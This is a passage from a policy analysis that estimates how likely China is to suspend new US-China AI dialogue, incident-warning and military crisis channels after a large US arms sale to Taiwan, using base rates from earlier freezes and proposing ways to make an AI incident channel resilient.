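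Adding eight cases lowers the mean probability of a broad freeze from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. Which of the remaining rows applies depends on which past sales most resemble the next one. The pending package is worth more than any sale China has responded to, which supports using the rows for large sales. But Xi will decide the response, and he has not responded to a large sale with a broad freeze since he took over in 2012. His government has usually preferred sanctions on companies.

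These ranges are also too narrow because the formula treats the sales as independent, although several came within months of each other under the same leaders. China may have postponed meetings that nobody reported, which would make the "any" rows too low. The $1 billion threshold excludes a much smaller sale in June 2024, which China blamed for its withdrawal from arms control talks.

A different selection effect makes every row except the first look somewhat safer than it is. Presidents have often delayed notifying Congress until after a summit or dropped the weapon Beijing disliked most, so the record consists mainly of sales that a president thought relations could withstand. A package announced at a worse moment might provoke a stronger response than average.

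A reasonable estimate for the pending package is a 25 per cent chance that China imposes a broad freeze, a 35 per cent chance that it cuts something smaller, and a 40 per cent chance that it responds with no known effect on official talks. These figures are a judgement based on the table, and another analyst could defend a chance of a broad freeze between 10 and 40 per cent.

### Which AI channels resemble the contacts that stopped?

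In 2008–10 China tended to cancel contacts that were visible, scheduled and under the PLA's control. The next table compares the three new channels on those points and on how much each side wants them. The last two rows use criteria inferred from the earlier freezes.

| | AI dialogue | AI incident channel | Military crisis memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Treasury; He Lifeng's trade team | Not announced; Treasury negotiated it | Pentagon; PLA |
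| Visibility | High, as a summit result | Low once it works | High at signing, then low |
| Scheduled meetings | Essential | Only for setting it up | Needed until signing |
| Keener side | Probably the United States | Probably the United States | Unclear; delay attributed to Washington |
| Closest contact in 2008–10 | Strategic and Economic Dialogue, or vice-ministerial security talks | Defence telephone link | Maritime safety talks |
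| What happened to it | Dialogue held in 2010; security talks postponed | No recorded use | Held late both times |

The AI dialogue is the hardest channel to classify. Economic officials run it, and officials like them attended the Strategic and Economic Dialogue that China hosted in the middle of the second freeze. But its subject is closer to that of the civilian-led security talks, and China postponed talks on arms control or non-proliferation in both freezes and again in 2024. Civilian leadership alone therefore offers limited protection against suspension. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit, China also suspended climate talks and counter-narcotics cooperation, though the PLA ran neither.

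The AI channel's link to trade gives it better protection. He Lifeng's consultations cover tariffs and American farm exports, and China would lose a great deal if it broke them off over an arms sale to Taiwan. It could still keep the trade meetings and drop AI from the agenda. China would lose almost no trade by doing this, so the move would put little pressure on Washington.

Beijing has endorsed the dialogue more warmly than it ever endorsed routine military talks. On 28 September the foreign ministry's spokesman called exchanges on AI "integral" to the relationship the two presidents want, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China Central Television (2026) presented the new dialogue and channel as part of an effort to stop friction in one field from spreading to the whole relationship. In the same report,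 Da Wei, who directs a security research centre at Tsinghua University, called them especially important. If Chinese officials mean this, suspending the AI talks over Taiwan would make them look foolish.

Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it shows approval from the top in Beijing. That approval lets Chinese officials take part, but the same leaders can withdraw it. General Xu Caihou agreed on a full programme of military exchanges with Robert Gates in October 2009, and China suspended it 95 days later in the second freeze.

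AI probably differs from the disputes at sea because both countries fear accidents. The PLA wanted American reconnaissance to stop, so a little danger at sea served its purpose. An AI system that escaped control or helped criminals attack banks could harm China directly. Before the May summit, Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that a model built in either country could be misused anywhere and that Chinese models would soon match the hacking abilities of American ones. Xi has called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI, but no Chinese leader called for similar efforts on reconnaissance flights.

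The United States still seems to want the incident channel more than China does, since Washington proposed the alert system and the US treasury secretary pushed for the channel before the summit. Jeannette Chu, who was the US embassy's export control attaché in Beijing during both freezes, thinks the talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her describing dialogue as a form of "self-preservation". Major General Luo Yuan's rule was to cancel the exchanges that the Americans valued. Under that rule, every official who explains how useful the talks are to Washington makes them a slightly better target for suspension.

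This balance could change quickly. In May, Bessent doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The leading Chinese models trailed the American ones on benchmark scores by about 9 per cent in May but only about 3 per cent by October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily. As China's models improve, it has more reason to fear accidents of its own but may have less to learn from American officials.

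All three channels are new, which makes them easier to drop. Only one meeting of the AI dialogue is confirmed, so few officials on either side have careers or habits tied to it. The incident channel and the memorandum are even more vulnerable while they remain unfinished, because China could stall them without an announcement by not scheduling the next negotiating session. The defence telephone link took four years to get from the first American proposal to a signed agreement.

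The estimates above can be combined with these comparisons. If China imposes a broad freeze, there is perhaps an even chance that it includes the AI dialogue, because in 2010 one plausible precedent survived and the other did not. If the response is narrower, the chance is lower. None of the three smaller cuts after large packages is known to have touched a civilian dialogue, and the uniform-prior formula turns none in three into 20 per cent. The overall chance that the next large package interrupts the AI dialogue is then

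0.25 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. The memorandum is at greater risk if it is still unsigned, because it belongs to the two militaries. With a 90 per cent chance of delay in a broad freeze and 50 per cent in a narrow one, the total is about 40 per cent. For a working incident channel the risk of a declared suspension is probably well below that of the dialogue. China never announced that it was cutting the telephone link, though nobody is known to have tested whether the PLA would answer.

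### Triggers other than arms sales

China may be more likely to suspend AI talks over chip controls than over an arms sale to Taiwan. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on relations after the Shenzhen meeting. Chip controls concern the same technology as the talks, and the same economic officials deal with both. China could refuse to discuss AI safety with a government that is restricting its supply of AI chips, and that would be easier to explain than suspending the talks over Taiwan.

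Placing AI inside the trade consultations therefore lowers the risk that comes from association with the PLA but raises the risk from the tariff dispute. At the September summit the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If the truce collapsed, the September arrangement would leave the AI dialogue without its usual meeting place.

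The United States could also suspend the AI dialogue, as it did military contacts in 1989 and 2001. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supports talks with China but has warned that they must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. If China tried to use the dialogue for that purpose, the United States might end it even without a dispute over Taiwan.

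### What a gap of months would mean

If China did suspend the AI talks, the earlier freezes suggest a gap of five to twelve months. The talks would probably resume closer to five months if lower-ranking officials run them, and closer to twelve if Bessent and He Lifeng have to meet in person.

Frequent summits might shorten a suspension of AI talks. Both earlier suspensions ended as the two presidents prepared to meet, and Trump and Xi exchanged visits within half a year in 2026. But summits could also lengthen a suspension, because a president who wants them to go well will delay the arms sale until they are over, and China would then respond when the next summit was far off.

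A suspension of this length would damage the dialogue, but the dialogue could survive it. Talks held every few months would lose two or three sessions, while yearly talks might lose none, as happened with the lower-level defence policy talks in 2008–09. Each side's knowledge of the other's technology could be badly out of date when talks resumed, because the benchmark gap narrowed from 9 to 3 per cent in about five months, the length of the shortest suspension.

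For the incident channel the same gap would defeat the purpose. Bessent described a means of warning the other side promptly, which for a fast-spreading cyberattack would have to mean hours. Five months is roughly 3,600 hours. The damage depends on how often serious incidents happen, and nobody knows that rate for AI. If incidents that need a warning occur independently at an average of *r* a year, the chance of at least one during a gap of *t* years is

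1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

If serious incidents happen once a year on average, the chance of at least one during a freeze is about 34 per cent for a five-month freeze and 63 per cent for a twelve-month one. If they happen once every four years, the chances fall to 10 and 22 per cent. A long freeze would therefore be more likely than not to overlap with a serious incident only if such incidents were fairly common.

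Officials would still have other ways to pass on a warning, such as embassies and attachés. These were enough for the *Impeccable* incident in 2009, because the ships had already separated and a delay of days did not matter. They were too slow in 2001, when nobody in Beijing returned the American ambassador's calls during the first critical hours. An embassy would also struggle with technical questions, such as whether an attack came from an AI system acting without instructions. Only the developer or a specialist agency could answer that, and the embassy would first have to find the right person to ask.

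### Building a channel that a freeze would not reach

The defence telephone link suggests the value of a permanent connection that works without visits. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK that aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three of the institute's experts, argues for regular contact before an emergency. Both the line and the contact are needed. A permanent line can stay open when visits are cancelled, but the experience of 2001 suggests that equipment is of little use if officials have no habit of answering.

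Chan's proposal could create that habit. It starts with "selective sharing", in which each side passes on limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and adds more as trust grows. These small messages would also test the line, which nobody seems to have done with the telephone link in 2008–10. If two duty offices exchanged a short message every week, each would learn within days that the other had stopped replying. Chan did not propose the messages as a test, and that use is inferred from the freezes. The drawback is that Beijing could stop the messages as a new form of protest.

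Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes to turn the AI talks into "a structured ongoing dialogue". He also wants technical exchanges on practical problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A regular schedule would make the talks harder to neglect, but it would also give China more to suspend. The second freeze disrupted more than the first partly because more exchanges were scheduled for 2010. The two governments should probably keep the incident channel legally and administratively separate from the dialogue, so that cancelling a session would not affect it.

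The same reasoning applies to adding AI incidents to the military memorandum. Some of the most dangerous incidents would involve weapons, but the channels the PLA controls are the most likely to stop after an arms sale. A civilian AI channel with its own staff, alongside a military one, would give each side another way to reach the other if the military channel stopped.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He prefers standards, principles and guidelines because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control would need. The Taiwan record adds a reason he did not give, which is that an AI dialogue labeled arms control would fall into the category of civilian talks that China cuts most readily.

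The two governments could deal with the problem more directly by pledging in advance to keep the incident channel open during any dispute, including one over Taiwan. The seven-point consensus of 2009 lacked such a pledge, so China could suspend exchanges without breaking a specific commitment and claim to be withholding goodwill. No court could enforce a pledge, and a leadership angry enough to suspend everything would ignore it. It would help in less extreme cases, where Chinese officials were choosing between several forms of protest and suspending the channel would break Xi's word. The United States would have to make the same promise, and so give up suspending the channel as a sanction of its own.

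Beijing might ask for a pledge on arms sales in return for a promise to keep an AI channel open, and an American president could not agree without coming close to breaking the Six Assurances. A promise that covered only warnings about AI incidents, and did not mention the state of relations, would be easier to keep separate from arms sales. It would also need to define an incident, which the September texts do not do. Otherwise, either side could stop answering and claim that nothing serious enough to require a reply had happened.

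Multilateral arrangements are another possibility, because China continued its multilateral military contacts during both earlier freezes. If several governments shared a network for AI warnings, China would have to snub all of them to protest against one. CATALINK would suit this because it is designed to be global, but it is unlikely for now because the Trump administration dislikes anything resembling global governance.

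Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two countries' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. If each government adopted such requirements in its own law, they would stay in force during a freeze because they don't depend on communication.

Timing is the hardest choice. The channels are most vulnerable while unfinished, so American officials have a reason to complete them before Trump notifies Congress of the arms package. But if Beijing learned that the package was waiting for the channels, it could delay the sale by negotiating slowly. The administration would do better to pursue the sale and the channels on separate schedules, even at some risk to the channels, because China is more likely to suspend a contact that has already helped it delay a sale.
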